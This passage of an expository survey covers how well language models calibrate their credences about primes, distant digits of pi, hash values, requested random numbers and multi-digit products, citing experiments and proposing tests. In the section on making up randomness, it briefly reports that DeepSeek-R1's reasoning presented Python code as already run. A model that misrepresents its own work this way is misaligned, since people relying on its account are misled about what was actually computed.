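The network in *Neural Prime Sieves* (Kakkar, 2026) has an easier task. It receives a number p already known to be prime and predicts, among other things, whether p is a twin prime, meaning that p − 2 or p + 2 is also prime. The inputs include p's residues modulo the first twelve primes and its distance from the previous prime. If that distance is 2, p is a twin prime, and this identifies about half of all twin primes. For other values of p, the residues show whether any prime up to 37 divides p + 2.

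Near 500 million, 12.9% of primes are twins. Over three training runs, the network found 97% of them on average, and its other scores imply that about 39% of the primes it marked were twins. Applying the two checks directly, by marking p if the distance is 2 or no prime up to 37 divides p + 2, would find every twin, and about 49% of the marked primes would be twins.

| Experiment | Density | Model: share of marked numbers that are right, share found | Simple rule | Rule: the same two shares |
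|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolpakov and Rocke, primes | 6.4% | 6.9%, 35% | Odd | 12.8%, 100% |
| Dodgson and colleagues, primes | 5.3% | 19%, 26% | No factor of 2, 3 or 5 | 20%, 100% |
| Kakkar, twin primes | 12.9% | 39%, 97% | Distance of 2, or no factor of p + 2 up to 37 | 49%, 100% |

Kakkar also emphasises that the share of non-twin primes the network identified rose from 81% to 98% as the numbers grew to 10¹⁶, and interprets this as a better grasp of the pattern. Over the same range, the share of twins it found fell from 94% to 53%, roughly the share that could be identified from the distance alone. A network that became more likely to answer "not a twin" as the numbers grew would show both changes. None of the three experiments gives evidence of a pattern in the primes beyond density and small divisors.

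### From small networks to language models

Charton's networks were trained on hundreds of millions of labelled pairs, while the ordinary text used to train language models rarely mentions whether a randomly chosen twelve-digit number is prime. That could hurt a language model, but the text also contains divisibility rules and worked examples, and a rule can help more than many labels. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Integers Based on Residue Classes via Modern Deep Learning Algorithms*, trained the language model BERT to find a number's remainder when divided by 3. It did no better than chance when given the separate digits, but it was always right once they added the sum of the digits to the input.

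A model can know a divisibility rule without being able to apply it in a direct answer, and training on text may never have taught it to add the digits of a long number without written steps. Charton's results suggest that models first learn to check divisibility by 2 and 5, which depends only on the last digit, then by 3 much later and by 7 later still. The twelve-digit test described in the previous section should show the same order. Training on text may still help models learn these checks, because short numbers are common in text and Charton's networks did better with more short numbers.

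The limits on the Möbius function apply less directly to primality. Nobody knows a fast way to compute the Möbius function, so any reasoner with limited computation can reasonably give even odds on its sign. Primality has fast tests, so a model could reasonably base its credence on small divisors alone only when it answers directly.

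## Digits of pi and hash values: questions whose answer should look random

Without a fast way to compute the Möbius function, a bounded reasoner can do little better than assign even odds to its sign. Similarly, it should give each possible value of a distant digit of pi a probability of about 1/10. A hash function turns a text into a scrambled string called a hash value, and each of the sixteen possible values of a character in that string should get about 1/16. Departures from these probabilities are easy to see, but it is harder to decide which digits of pi are distant enough to be unpredictable for a particular model.

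### Why the target is 10%

In November 2025 the technology site StorageReview finished computing 314 trillion decimals of pi. This was still the record on 25 October 2026, according to Yee's *y-cruncher*, the website of the program StorageReview used. If the ten digits were equally common, each would occur 31.4 trillion times. In the counts from StorageReview's *Benchmark Validation File* (2025), the most common digit, 8, exceeds that figure by 11.3 million, and the least common, 9, falls short by 10.7 million. If the digits were random, each count would have a standard deviation of 5.3 million, so gaps of this size are ordinary. Someone who always guessed 8 would have been right 10.000004% of the time.

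Digit frequencies vary more in short stretches. In *The Afterlife of Pi*, Samora (2026) counts the digits in the 607 decimals that William Shanks worked out by hand and published in 1853. Only 44 are sevens, when about 61 would be expected. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan noticed the shortage, but roughly one in ten random strings of this length has at least one digit that rare.

Equal digit counts alone don't justify giving each digit 10%, since 0123456789 repeated forever has them too. Mathematicians use a stronger property called normality. A number is normal in base 10 if every string of m digits appears with a long-run frequency of 1/10ᵐ. Each digit then follows any given string a tenth of the time, so the preceding few digits don't help predict the next one. Almost all real numbers are normal in every base, but nobody had proved pi normal in any base as of 2014, when Bailey and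 Borwein wrote *Pi Day Is Upon Us Again and We Still Do Not Know*. They also describe a statistical test of about four trillion base-16 digits of pi, which made it "extraordinarily unlikely" that pi is not normal in that base.

The question still appears to be open in December 2026. *Irrationality exponent of π* (Cook, 2026) explains the nearest recent advance, OpenAI's proof that pi has an irrationality exponent of 2. The exponent measures how closely fractions can approximate a number, and it is 2 for almost all real numbers. The result limits runs of a single digit. Far enough along, a run of zeros that starts after n decimals can't be much longer than n. But a number could satisfy this limit and still have runs of zeros about as long as all the digits before them, which no normal number has.

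A proof that pi is normal would hardly change the target credence of 10% for each digit. Champernowne's number, 0.123456789101112…, which strings together the whole numbers, is normal in base 10, but anyone can work out a distant digit. The one-digit and two-digit numbers fill the first 189 places. The remaining 811 places up to the thousandth hold 270 three-digit numbers, from 100 to 369, and the first digit of 370. The thousandth digit is therefore 3, and a credence of 10% would be a mistake. For pi, 10% is right because nobody knows how to get from a position to its digit with little computation. Logical induction requires the same condition.

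### How far memory, written working and code reach

When a model answers directly, the target probability depends on what it remembers. The probability it gives the digit it names should equal the share of digits it gets right at similar positions. If a model is right at 55% of positions between 900 and 1,000, it should assign 55% to its answer there and 5% to each of the other nine digits. As the position grows, the probability it assigns to its answer should fall from nearly 100% to 10% and stay there.

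Reciting pi is easier than naming the digit at a given position, because websites and books usually print the digits in order without numbering them. A model that has memorised a thousand decimals may need to write them out and count to find the 437th, so written reasoning can help it identify more digits without calculating them.

A model may already remember most of the digits of pi that it could realistically calculate in writing, so written calculation may add little. Shanks spent nearly two and a half years on his 607 decimals, and Bailey and Borwein note that only the first 527 were right. Samora cites an estimate that his later extension to 707 decimals would have filled over 5,000 pages. The series that David and Gregory Chudnovsky used is more efficient. It gains 14 decimals per term, so about 50 terms would be enough for 707 decimals. But each term requires arithmetic on numbers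 hundreds of digits long, and an early mistake makes everything after it wrong.

A model that can run code can find far more digits of pi. The laptops in Yee's benchmarks took between 10 seconds and two and a half minutes to compute a billion decimals. The table is based on the assumptions that the model remembers no digits beyond the first few thousand and that its code runs for a few minutes at most.

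| Decimal place | Direct answer | Written working | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | Near 100% for 5 | Near 100% for 5 | 100% for 5 |
| 437th | Depends on recall | Near 100% if the model can recite that far | 100% for the computed digit |
| 87,653rd | 10% for each digit | 10% for each digit | 100% for the computed digit |
| 10¹⁵th | 10% for each digit | 10% for each digit | 10% for each digit |

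Some distant digits are exceptions because people have quoted them. In a 1993 episode of *The Simpsons*, the shopkeeper Apu says he can recite pi to 40,000 places and that the last digit is 1. Bailey and Borwein report that one of them supplied the digit, and it matches StorageReview's file. The file also lists the 50 decimals leading up to each of dozens of round positions. A model could therefore reasonably be confident that the billionth decimal is 9 while assigning a 10% probability to each possible value of a digit a few hundred places later.

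### The Bailey–Borwein–Plouffe formula

In base 16, or hexadecimal, the digits run from 0 to 9 and then from A to F, and pi begins 3.243F6A88. A computer search in the mid-1990s found a formula that gives any of these digits without the earlier ones:

π = Σ (1/16ᵏ) × [4/(8k + 1) − 2/(8k + 4) − 1/(8k + 5) − 1/(8k + 6)], summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Multiplying every term by 16³ moves the first three digits to the left of the point, so only the fractional part matters for finding the fourth. The term for k = 1 includes 4 × 256/9. Since 256 leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 9, replacing 256/9 with 4/9 changes only the whole-number part. Similar replacements keep every number small, and repeated squaring finds the remainders quickly, as in Fermat's test for primes. Terms beyond k = 3 shrink so fast that a few are enough. The total has a fractional part of 0.9635, and 16 × 0.9635 is about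 15.4, so the digit is 15, or F. Each hexadecimal digit stands for four binary digits, in this case 1111.

Bailey and Borwein report that Ed Karrels used this method in 2013 to find 26 hexadecimal digits starting at position one quadrillion. The formula saves memory but not much computation, because the number of terms still grows in proportion to the position. It is therefore almost no help to a model that must answer directly about a distant digit, and the target probability for each of the 16 possible digits is 1/16, or 6.25%. The method also doesn't work for decimal digits, because nobody has found a comparable formula with powers of 10 in place of powers of 16.

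Language models may have memorized more hexadecimal digits of pi than one would guess. The Blowfish cipher uses the first 8,336 hexadecimal digits of pi's fractional part as constants, and programmers have copied them widely into public code.

### Hash values

A hash function turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, produces 64 hexadecimal characters. The same input always gives the same string, but changing one letter of the input gives a string that looks unrelated.

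The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and many programming tutorials print it, so a model can be justifiably confident of those characters. For a new input, such as twenty random letters, a model answering directly should give each of the 16 possible characters a probability of 6.25%. Even a one-letter input goes through 64 rounds of mixing, each using the result of the one before. A network with about a hundred layers has little room to carry out these rounds, and predicting ordinary text rarely requires them. As with pi, nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, so this target is based on the failure of attempts to find one.

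Traced reasoning makes the calculation possible, but a single error changes the result completely. Suppose a model completes all the rounds without error 40% of the time. When it makes an error, its first character still matches by luck one time in sixteen. The character it computes should therefore get 40% + 60%/16 = 43.75%, and each of the others 3.75%. With code, the computed character should get 100%. A computer can hash any new input, but an experimenter can make the task easier in steps by using fewer rounds.

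StorageReview's file combines the two kinds of question by giving the SHA-256 hash of the 100 decimals of pi that follow the 314-trillionth, without printing the decimals themselves. Anyone who later computes them can check the result against the hash. There are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 digits and about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, so the hash in principle rules out all but about 10²³ of the strings. The only known way to use this information is to try strings one by one, which would take far too long. A reasoner who has read the hash should therefore still give a probability of 10% to each possible value of each decimal.

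### What a favourite digit costs

An even spread over ten digits has a log loss of ln 10 = 2.303 nats per digit, where a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. Suppose a model instead gives its favourite digit 30% and shares the rest equally, which leaves 7.8% for each of the others. The favourite is right a tenth of the time, so the average is

0.1 × (−ln 0.3) + 0.9 × (−ln 0.0778) = 0.120 + 2.299 = 2.419.

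| Credence in the favourite | Credence in each other digit | Mean log loss | Share of answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.303 | 10% |
| 30% | 7.8% | 2.419 | 10% |
| 70% | 3.3% | 3.097 | 10% |
| 99% | 0.11% | 6.123 | 10% |

Accuracy is the same in every row, so counting correct answers can't reveal the error. The extra loss is minus the average of ln(10q) and depends only on the model's ten probabilities, q₀ to q₉. An experimenter can therefore score a model on the 10¹⁵th decimal of pi, although nobody has computed it. For a hash character, the even spread gives a loss of ln 16 = 2.773 nats.

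These scores apply to a model's credences, not to the digit it names when forced to choose one. In a forced choice, answering 7 every time is as good as any other policy. Models also have favourites when asked for a random number, so always answering 7 may only reflect that habit. A model can name 7 without error if it gives 7 a 10% chance, but a 30% chance would be a mistake.

### What models do with pi

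In the most direct experiment, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024, *Experts Don't Cheat*) trained a small transformer, with 19 million parameters, to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The training answers were true statements that might name the digit, spell it or say whether it was even. Early digits came up more often than later ones, so the network had more chances to memorise them.

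Ordinary token probabilities are hard to interpret because the wording of answers varies. "That is 7" may be unlikely because the network gives the digit 7 a low probability or because the answer could be phrased differently. Johnson and colleagues dealt with this by training on pairs of answers to the same request, so that the network could use one answer to predict the other. Suppose a quarter of answers take the form "That is" plus a digit. If the network gives the digit 7 a probability of 100%, it gives "That is 7" a probability of 25%, with or without a first answer. If it gives all ten digits equal probability, "That is 7" starts at 2.5% and rises to 25% after a first answer that contains the 7. Dividing the probability without a first answer by the probability with one gives 1 when the network can predict the digit and 0.1 when it is guessing blindly.

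Johnson and colleagues then drew 120 statements for each position from 1 to 3,000. The share of false statements was usually slightly below the limit that this ratio implies, so the network's probabilities contained information about which digits it had learned. The ratio also filtered out false statements at least as well as the other methods they tried, including one based on the probability of the whole statement. The ratio sometimes failed on malformed answers, where it could exceed 10,000. The experiment shows that training can teach a network to separate remembered digits from guesses, but ordinary language models don't receive this training.

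For larger models, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that can look up passages in a huge text database. In one sample, the model had to continue pi from its first 100 decimals. It produced wrong digits without the database and copied correct ones with it. The wrong digits don't prove overconfidence, because a model that gives every digit a 10% probability but has to keep writing will also produce a confident-looking string, with about nine in ten digits wrong.

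Chatbots have also given contradictory answers about the digits of pi. When asked where 1026 occurs, Qwen2.5-Max answered position 39. When asked which four digits start there, it correctly answered 7169. Five other chatbots also named a position and then gave digits other than 1026 for it. Qwen had apparently memorized the early digits but didn't use them to check its first answer.

No one appears to have published measurements of how many decimal places of pi current models can recite, or of whether they give a digit a 10% probability while repeatedly naming the same digit.

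### A test for distant digits and new hashes

An experimenter could compute a billion decimals of pi and sample up to 400 positions at random from each of several bands: 1 to 100, 101 to 1,000, and so on up to a billion. A last band beyond 10¹⁵ would need no answer key. With reasoning and tools off, the model would first name the digit at each position, then, in separate sessions, give a percentage for each of the ten digits. A second run with reasoning on would show how much recitation and written calculation help.

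The share of correct answers in each band shows how far into pi the model has memorised the digits, and its stated probabilities should fall as that share falls. In a band of 400 positions where the model is guessing, about 10% of its answers will be right, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. If it still states 90% confidence there, its confidence doesn't reflect the limits of what it has memorised. If it assigns 10% to its own answer but 20% to 7 at every position, its preference for 7 has affected its probabilities as well as its answers.

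The question must specify how to count the digits. "The tenth digit of pi" is 5 if the count starts after the decimal point and 3 if it includes the leading 3, so a reasoner who can't tell which is meant should divide its credence between the two answers. The sample answers that Johnson and colleagues print for digit 24 describe a 6. The 24th digit after the decimal point is 3, and 6 would be right only if the count included both the leading 3 and the decimal point.

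The digits of the position can act as a surface cue. If the model names 3 more often for the 87,653rd digit than for the 87,652nd, and does the same for other positions that end in 3, it may be copying the 3 from the question. Writing some positions in words would help test this.

The experimenter should list digits quoted online separately, including those at round positions, the 40,000th decimal and the six consecutive nines that start at the 762nd. Each listed item should have a comparison digit a few hundred places away that no well-known page singles out. Shanks's wrong digits after the 527th decimal are also online, and a model that repeats them is reproducing a bad source. For comparison, the experimenter can ask about distant decimals of the square root of a random ten-digit number, which are very unlikely to be in the model's training data.

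For hashes, the experimenter can compare famous inputs, random strings and near copies of famous inputs, such as "hellp" instead of "hello". The near copies have completely different hashes, so the model should assign each of the 16 possible hexadecimal characters a probability of 6.25%. A model that predicts 2cf24dba, the start of the SHA-256 hash of "hello", for "hellp" is responding to the resemblance between the inputs. The prompt should also name the function and the exact input. Otherwise, the model may assign a high probability to zero as the first character because its training text included Bitcoin hashes, which miners select for beginning with many zeros.

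## Asking a model for a random number

Models tend to favour certain answers, such as 7, when a choice is arbitrary. A request for a random number has no correct answer, so it can be used to measure this habit separately from any belief about the digits of pi.

Three abilities are easy to confuse. A reasoner has an even credence over the digits if it gives each one a probability of 10%. It can describe an even distribution if it can write those ten probabilities down. It produces an even distribution if it names each digit about a tenth of the time over many separate requests. People can't imitate a fair die even when they know that each face is equally likely. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) cites four surveys in which 1,770 people gave the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind, and 28% of them said 7.

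A request for a random number has no correct answer for a model to be uncertain about, so log loss doesn't apply, and a model that always answers 7 hasn't shown a false belief. Evenly spread answers don't show that a model has credences, since a program that prints random digits has none. A bias toward certain numbers still matters for measuring credences, because it can affect the next-token probabilities that experimenters read when they ask about primes or digits.

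### Favourite answers

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (July 2026) sent GPT-4o 200 separate requests for each of several kinds of random item. They then repeated some of the requests, forbidding the most common answer.

| Request | Favourite | Share of calls | New favourite once forbidden | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
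| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 37 | 52% |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 3 | 71% |
| Letter from A to Z | G | 47% | K | 16% |
| Coin flip | Heads | 85% | not tested | not tested |

GPT-4o never answered 42 when that number was banned, but it mostly gave one other number instead, so a bias specific to 42 can't fully explain its answers. Five other instruction-tuned models each had a different most common answer between 1 and 100: 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

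Jang and colleagues also specified uneven odds. When they told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. When they told it to say 1 half the time and 5 half the time, it always said 1. GPT-4o evidently used the instructions, since its answer changed when the percentages were swapped and it never said 2, 3 or 4, but it responded as if they identified one best answer.

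The same model could describe these distributions well. Jang and colleagues measured errors by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions match. Over five sets of odds, the average distance was 0.52 for separate draws and 0.03 when GPT-4o wrote out the probabilities. This comparison favors description because the prompt contained the odds and the model only had to repeat them. A better test used 100 opinion-poll questions whose results the prompt didn't give. GPT-4o's direct estimates of the results had an average distance of 0.22 from the real ones. When it answered as 100 different imaginary respondents, the distance was 0.46.

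Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. With the 70–30 instruction, A's score was 14.75 higher than B's, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. Without any instruction about odds, the difference was only 6.50, so asking for B 30% of the time made B less likely. A temperature of T divides the difference by T, so getting a ratio of 7 to 3 from a difference of 14.75 requires T = 14.75/ln(7/3), or about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, at which A is still about 1,600 times as likely. High temperatures also make unrelated tokens more likely. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025), a study of 75,600 requests for random numbers, found that GPT-4o-mini added nonsense to 10–15% of its replies at a temperature of 2.

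### Reading the whole distribution

Counting answers gives only a rough measure of how a model spreads its probability across the numbers. Coronado-Blázquez made 100 calls for each combination of model, language, range and temperature. With 100 draws from 1 to 100, even a perfect generator leaves about 37 of the numbers unused, and the expected total variation distance between its counts and a uniform distribution is 0.37. As with yes-or-no answers, the counts depend on the sampling settings.

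Ansari avoided both problems by computing the probability of every possible answer. If a model writes 17 as two tokens, the calculation is

P(17) = P(1) × P(7 after 1) × P(stopping after 17).

Without the last factor, the probability of answering 1 would include every answer that begins with a 1. Ansari added the probabilities for spellings with and without a leading space, which takes at most 200 short runs for the numbers from 1 to 100. The result has no sampling error, though it leaves out unusual ways of splitting a number into tokens. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, so the study covered open models with up to 8 billion parameters.

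Like Li and colleagues, Ansari recorded the total probability of all valid answers. Complete, valid numbers made up only 2.7% of the output of the base version of Mistral-7B, which seemed to have the most even spread. Ansari excluded any model for which this total was below 10%. That left 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, and in all 15 the tuned version had a less even spread. The table shows five of the pairs, for numbers from 1 to 30. The largest possible distance from an even spread is 0.967.

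| Model | Distance from even, base | Distance from even, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

The tuned Gemma model gives 17 a probability of 99.96%. Sampling settings explain little of this concentration, since dropping the least likely tokens, as many services do, typically moved only another 3.5% of the probability.

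The base models had to continue a list of two worked examples, while the tuned ones received a chat request with the start of the answer filled in, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. But other researchers found the same contrast. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, collected 1,500 numbers from 0 to 10 from each of ten versions of Llama 3.1. On a chi-squared measure, the four tuned versions at each size were roughly ten or more times as far from even as the base model. The versions with 70 billion parameters did worse than those with 8 billion. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, read the probabilities that two versions of OLMo 3 gave the digits 0 to 9. The base model gave each digit between 5.7% and 13.6%, while the reasoning model, with its reasoning switched off, gave 69% to the digit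 3.

Predictable choices are harmful in some tasks. Gu and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro to inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern. It chose server C in 70% of 1,024 calls and server D in about 0.1%. An attacker who noticed this and targeted D would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the model chose evenly.

### When the prompt states the odds

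When a story describes a random draw with known odds, a model's next-token probabilities should match those odds. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) wrote passages in which someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles and takes out one whose colour the model has to predict. The next word should be "red" with a probability of 99/197, or 50.3%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. Treated as a credence that the marble is red, 99.7% would have an expected log loss of 2.89, compared with 0.69 for the correct probability.

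Lovering and colleagues varied the numbers, colours and wording to make 165,000 such problems, and compared the models with simple rules. Always giving 70% to the more numerous colour had an average error of 0.15 on their distance measure, and giving random probabilities had 0.27. The twelve tuned models did worse than both, with errors between 0.30 and 0.55. The base models' results are harder to interpret because they gave the two colours a combined probability of only 30–54%.

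The order of the colours acted as a surface cue. When purple came before white, GPT-4o-mini favoured purple in all 100 problems, whichever colour was more numerous. When white came first, it favoured the more numerous colour in 99 of 100.

*Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), a follow-up from Kensho, where Lovering works, tested newer models on 10,000 problems each. None came close to matching the odds. GPT-5.2 always favoured the more numerous colour, and GPT-4.1-mini almost always favoured the one listed first. The GPT-5 models return token probabilities only with reasoning switched off, so the test doesn't show what they would do after working out the ratio.

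Wagner and Abend's argument about accuracy partly justifies GPT-5.2's behaviour, because always naming the more likely colour gives the most correct predictions. However, Lovering and colleagues had told the tuned models to match their probabilities to the numbers. Accuracy also can't justify favouring whichever colour comes first.

Finding the correct probability in these problems takes one division, whereas checking a prime or computing a digit of pi takes much more work. If a tuned model's token probabilities are wrong on problems this simple, they are poor evidence of its credence that a twelve-digit number is prime. An experimenter can check for the same biases by reversing the order of "Yes or No" in the question about primes, and by comparing the model's probabilities for the 87,653rd digit of pi with its probabilities for "a random digit from 0 to 9". If both sets of probabilities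 are too high for 7 by the same amount, the bias probably has nothing to do with pi.

### Ways to spread the answers

One remedy is to ask for several numbers in a single reply, so that the model can balance each answer against the earlier ones. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's distance from an even spread over the numbers 1 to 5 fell from 0.60 when it gave one number per reply to 0.00 when it gave five. A list that contains each number exactly once is perfectly even, but fewer than 4% of random lists of five would do so.

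West and Potts also found that tuned models avoid repeats in lists of ten numbers from 0 to 10. A random list typically contains three repeats and has none only about once in 650 tries. The base models' lists also had three repeats most often, while every tuned model's lists most often had none. Gu and colleagues found that some long lists from Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the same pattern every ten numbers.

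The remedy also works poorly for more complicated distributions. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2, on 15 distributions, such as the bell curve. When the models generated 1,000 numbers in one reply, the median model passed a statistical test on 7% of the distributions. When the numbers came from 1,000 separate calls, ten of the 11 models passed on none.

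In a second approach, the model writes a random-looking string and calculates its answer from it. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, found that models often add up the characters' numerical codes and take the remainder after division. In the string "k7Q", for example, the codes are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing 243 by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, which could stand for tails. To choose A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, the model could divide by 10 and choose A if the remainder is from 0 to 6. Dividing 243 by 10 leaves 3, so the answer is A.

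Adding the codes of many characters can cancel out a bias in each one. Suppose 70% of a model's characters have odd codes, independently of one another. One character then gives tails 70% of the time. The sum of n codes is odd with probability (1 − (−0.4)ⁿ)/2, which is 53.2% for three characters and within 0.01 percentage points of 50% for ten. Misaki and Akiba proved a general version of this result. In their experiments, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B performed nearly as well as a real random number generator. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often got the calculation wrong.

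The weak point is independence. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with "K7mP9xQ2". Those eight characters add the same amount every time, so they contribute no randomness. In a separate test of six models, Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available characters.

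Guo and colleagues therefore have the model write two strings and compare them position by position, recording a 1 where the first string's character has the higher code and a 0 otherwise. If both characters come independently from the same distribution, either is equally likely to be higher, even if the distribution is lopsided. Only ties cause a bias, because they count as 0. With 29 equally common characters, 3.4% of comparisons are ties and 48.3% give a 1. The model then reads the row of digits as a binary fraction and converts it to a draw. This method gave the best results in 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution. It still fails if the model writes the same two strings each time.

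Written reasoning doesn't help if the model has to make up the random step. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to draw a number u between 0 and 1 and answer A if u was below 0.7. Its values of u all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it answered A every time. Coronado-Blázquez read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and found imaginary dice, invented clock times and Python code presented as already run. In about 10% of cases, the model generated the idea of using the decimals of pi, then dropped it because it couldn't recall enough of them.

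Models do much better when the randomness comes from outside. Gu and colleagues gave models the code of a random number generator and a seed, its starting number. Working through the code in writing, Qwen3-8B got the correct digit 97.5% of the time, but Qwen3-1.7B did so only 21.3% of the time. When the models had to choose their own seeds, they favoured certain numbers. Models could also use a supplied random number to make a choice. Given 0.639 and seven colours, Qwen3-32B multiplied the two numbers to get 4.48 and correctly chose the fifth colour. The larger models can therefore do the arithmetic but lack a good source of randomness.

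A tool can supply the random number, but this can fail too. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models run Python, the models called a standard random function without setting a seed. The system apparently restarted Python in the same state for each call, so the function kept returning the same number. Telling the models to seed the function from the clock helped, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always do so, and calls made at almost the same moment could still produce similar results. Gu and colleagues recommend a generator that keeps its state between calls.

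### Human habits or a single best answer

Coronado-Blázquez attributes the favourite numbers to human habits in the training text, noting that they vary with the language of the prompt. Results from base models give this some support. When Ansari asked for a number from 1 to 10, 7 was the most common answer from 11 of 16 base models, as it was from West and Potts's base models. Base models also gave the ends of a range 30–60% as often as the numbers in between, which fits a proposed explanation of why people choose 7.

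Tuned models concentrate on one answer more heavily than human habits in ordinary text can explain. Jang and colleagues measured OLMo-2 after each stage of its training. Its average distance from the requested odds was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training on example replies, 0.411 after training on preferences between replies, and 0.442 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. More training alone doesn't have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on code had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than its base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version's was 0.540.

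They also took the difference between the base and tuned parameters of Qwen2.5 and added varying amounts of it to the base model, using the same prompts each time. The distance from the requested odds rose steadily, from 0.198 for the base model to 0.459 with the full difference added and 0.519 with 125% of it. This is strong evidence that the tuning itself causes the concentration.

The idea that tuning favours one best answer also explains why GPT-4o switched from A to B when the odds were reversed, since people have no reason to prefer B in that case. Rewards aren't essential, however, because Mistral-7B's answers also became less even, and its developers describe its tuning as based on example replies, without rewards for preferred ones. Training on one example reply per request may be enough to produce the effect.

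The number a tuned model is most likely to choose is also hard to predict from ordinary text. Tuning made 17 more likely in ten of Ansari's 15 pairs and less likely in five. Qwen3-1.7B gave almost no probability to 17, its base model's most likely number, and gave 99.3% to 15. Tuned models also avoid multiples of 10, while base models choose them about as often as other numbers. If models had learned this from ordinary text, the base models should avoid them too.

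Models may instead pick up people's habits from the example replies used in tuning. Ansari couldn't test this because the tuning data for these models isn't public. But Jang and colleagues say OLMo-2's whole training pipeline has been released, so someone could search its example replies for requests for random numbers and count the answers.

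## Multi-digit arithmetic answered without working

The first and last digits of a product take almost no work to calculate, while the digits in between take most of the work. A model that answers without working should therefore give high probabilities to its first and last digits and lower probabilities to the middle ones. An experimenter can compare the model's probability for each digit with a separate target, whereas for distant digits of pi the target is 10% at every position.

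### The target for each digit of 592 × 392

Long multiplication gives 592 × 392 = 232,064 by working through the columns from right to left. Each column's running sum is the carry from the previous column plus the products of the digit pairs that belong there. Its last digit goes into the answer and the rest carries over.

| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
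| Units | 2×2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Tens | 9×2 + 2×9 | 0 | 36 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 5×2 + 9×9 + 2×3 | 3 | 100 | 0 |
| Thousands | 5×9 + 9×3 | 10 | 82 | 2 |
| Ten-thousands | 5×3 | 8 | 23 | 3 |
| Hundred-thousands | none | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A language model normally writes the leftmost digit first, but this procedure reaches that digit last. Rounding to 600 × 400 = 240,000 is a quicker way to estimate it. Of all pairs of whole numbers that round to 600 and 400, 98.4% have a product that begins with 2, and the rest begin with 1. Using only the leading digit of each number would not be enough, because the product of a number in the 500s and one in the 300s begins with 1 about 65% of the time and with 2 otherwise.

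Rounding helps little with the second digit, which is a 3 for only 17% of those pairs, and hardly at all with the third and fourth. The last digit must be 4, because both numbers end in 2. The tens digit must be even, because 2 × 2 carries nothing and the tens column therefore adds up to twice the sum of the two numbers' tens digits. A reasoner who notices this and stops there should give 20% to each of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. From left to right, the target credences in the six correct digits are then roughly 98%, 17%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 100%.

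The first digit is sometimes harder to work out. The square of 31,622 is 999,950,884 and the square of 31,623 is 1,000,014,129, so a reasoner who only rounds should be unsure whether the first digit is 9 or 1.

### Sure of the first digit, unsure of the last

Older open models predicted the first digit of a product well and the last digit badly. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) gave Llama 2 and Mistral-7B two worked examples and then a product to complete. They measured confidence by running each model many times with random parts of the network switched off and checking how the answers varied. Both sizes of Llama 2 confidently began 592 × 392 with the correct digit, 2. Multiplying only the leading digits (5 × 3 = 15) would have favoured a 1, so the result supports their guess that the models do something like rounding. The models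 gave the correct last digit, 4, in only about 20% of samples.

The table gives the average confidence in the correct digit, over ten problems of each size.

| Model | Digits in each number | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, with correct earlier digits supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 3 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Llama 2-13B | 3 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
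| Llama 2-7B | 5 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2-13B | 5 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

For five-digit numbers, both Llama 2 models did worse on the last digit than guessing from base rates would. Products of random numbers end in 0 27% of the time, but in 1, 3, 7 or 9 only 4% of the time each. Someone who knew these frequencies but not the numbers being multiplied would assign the correct last digit a probability of 14.5% on average.

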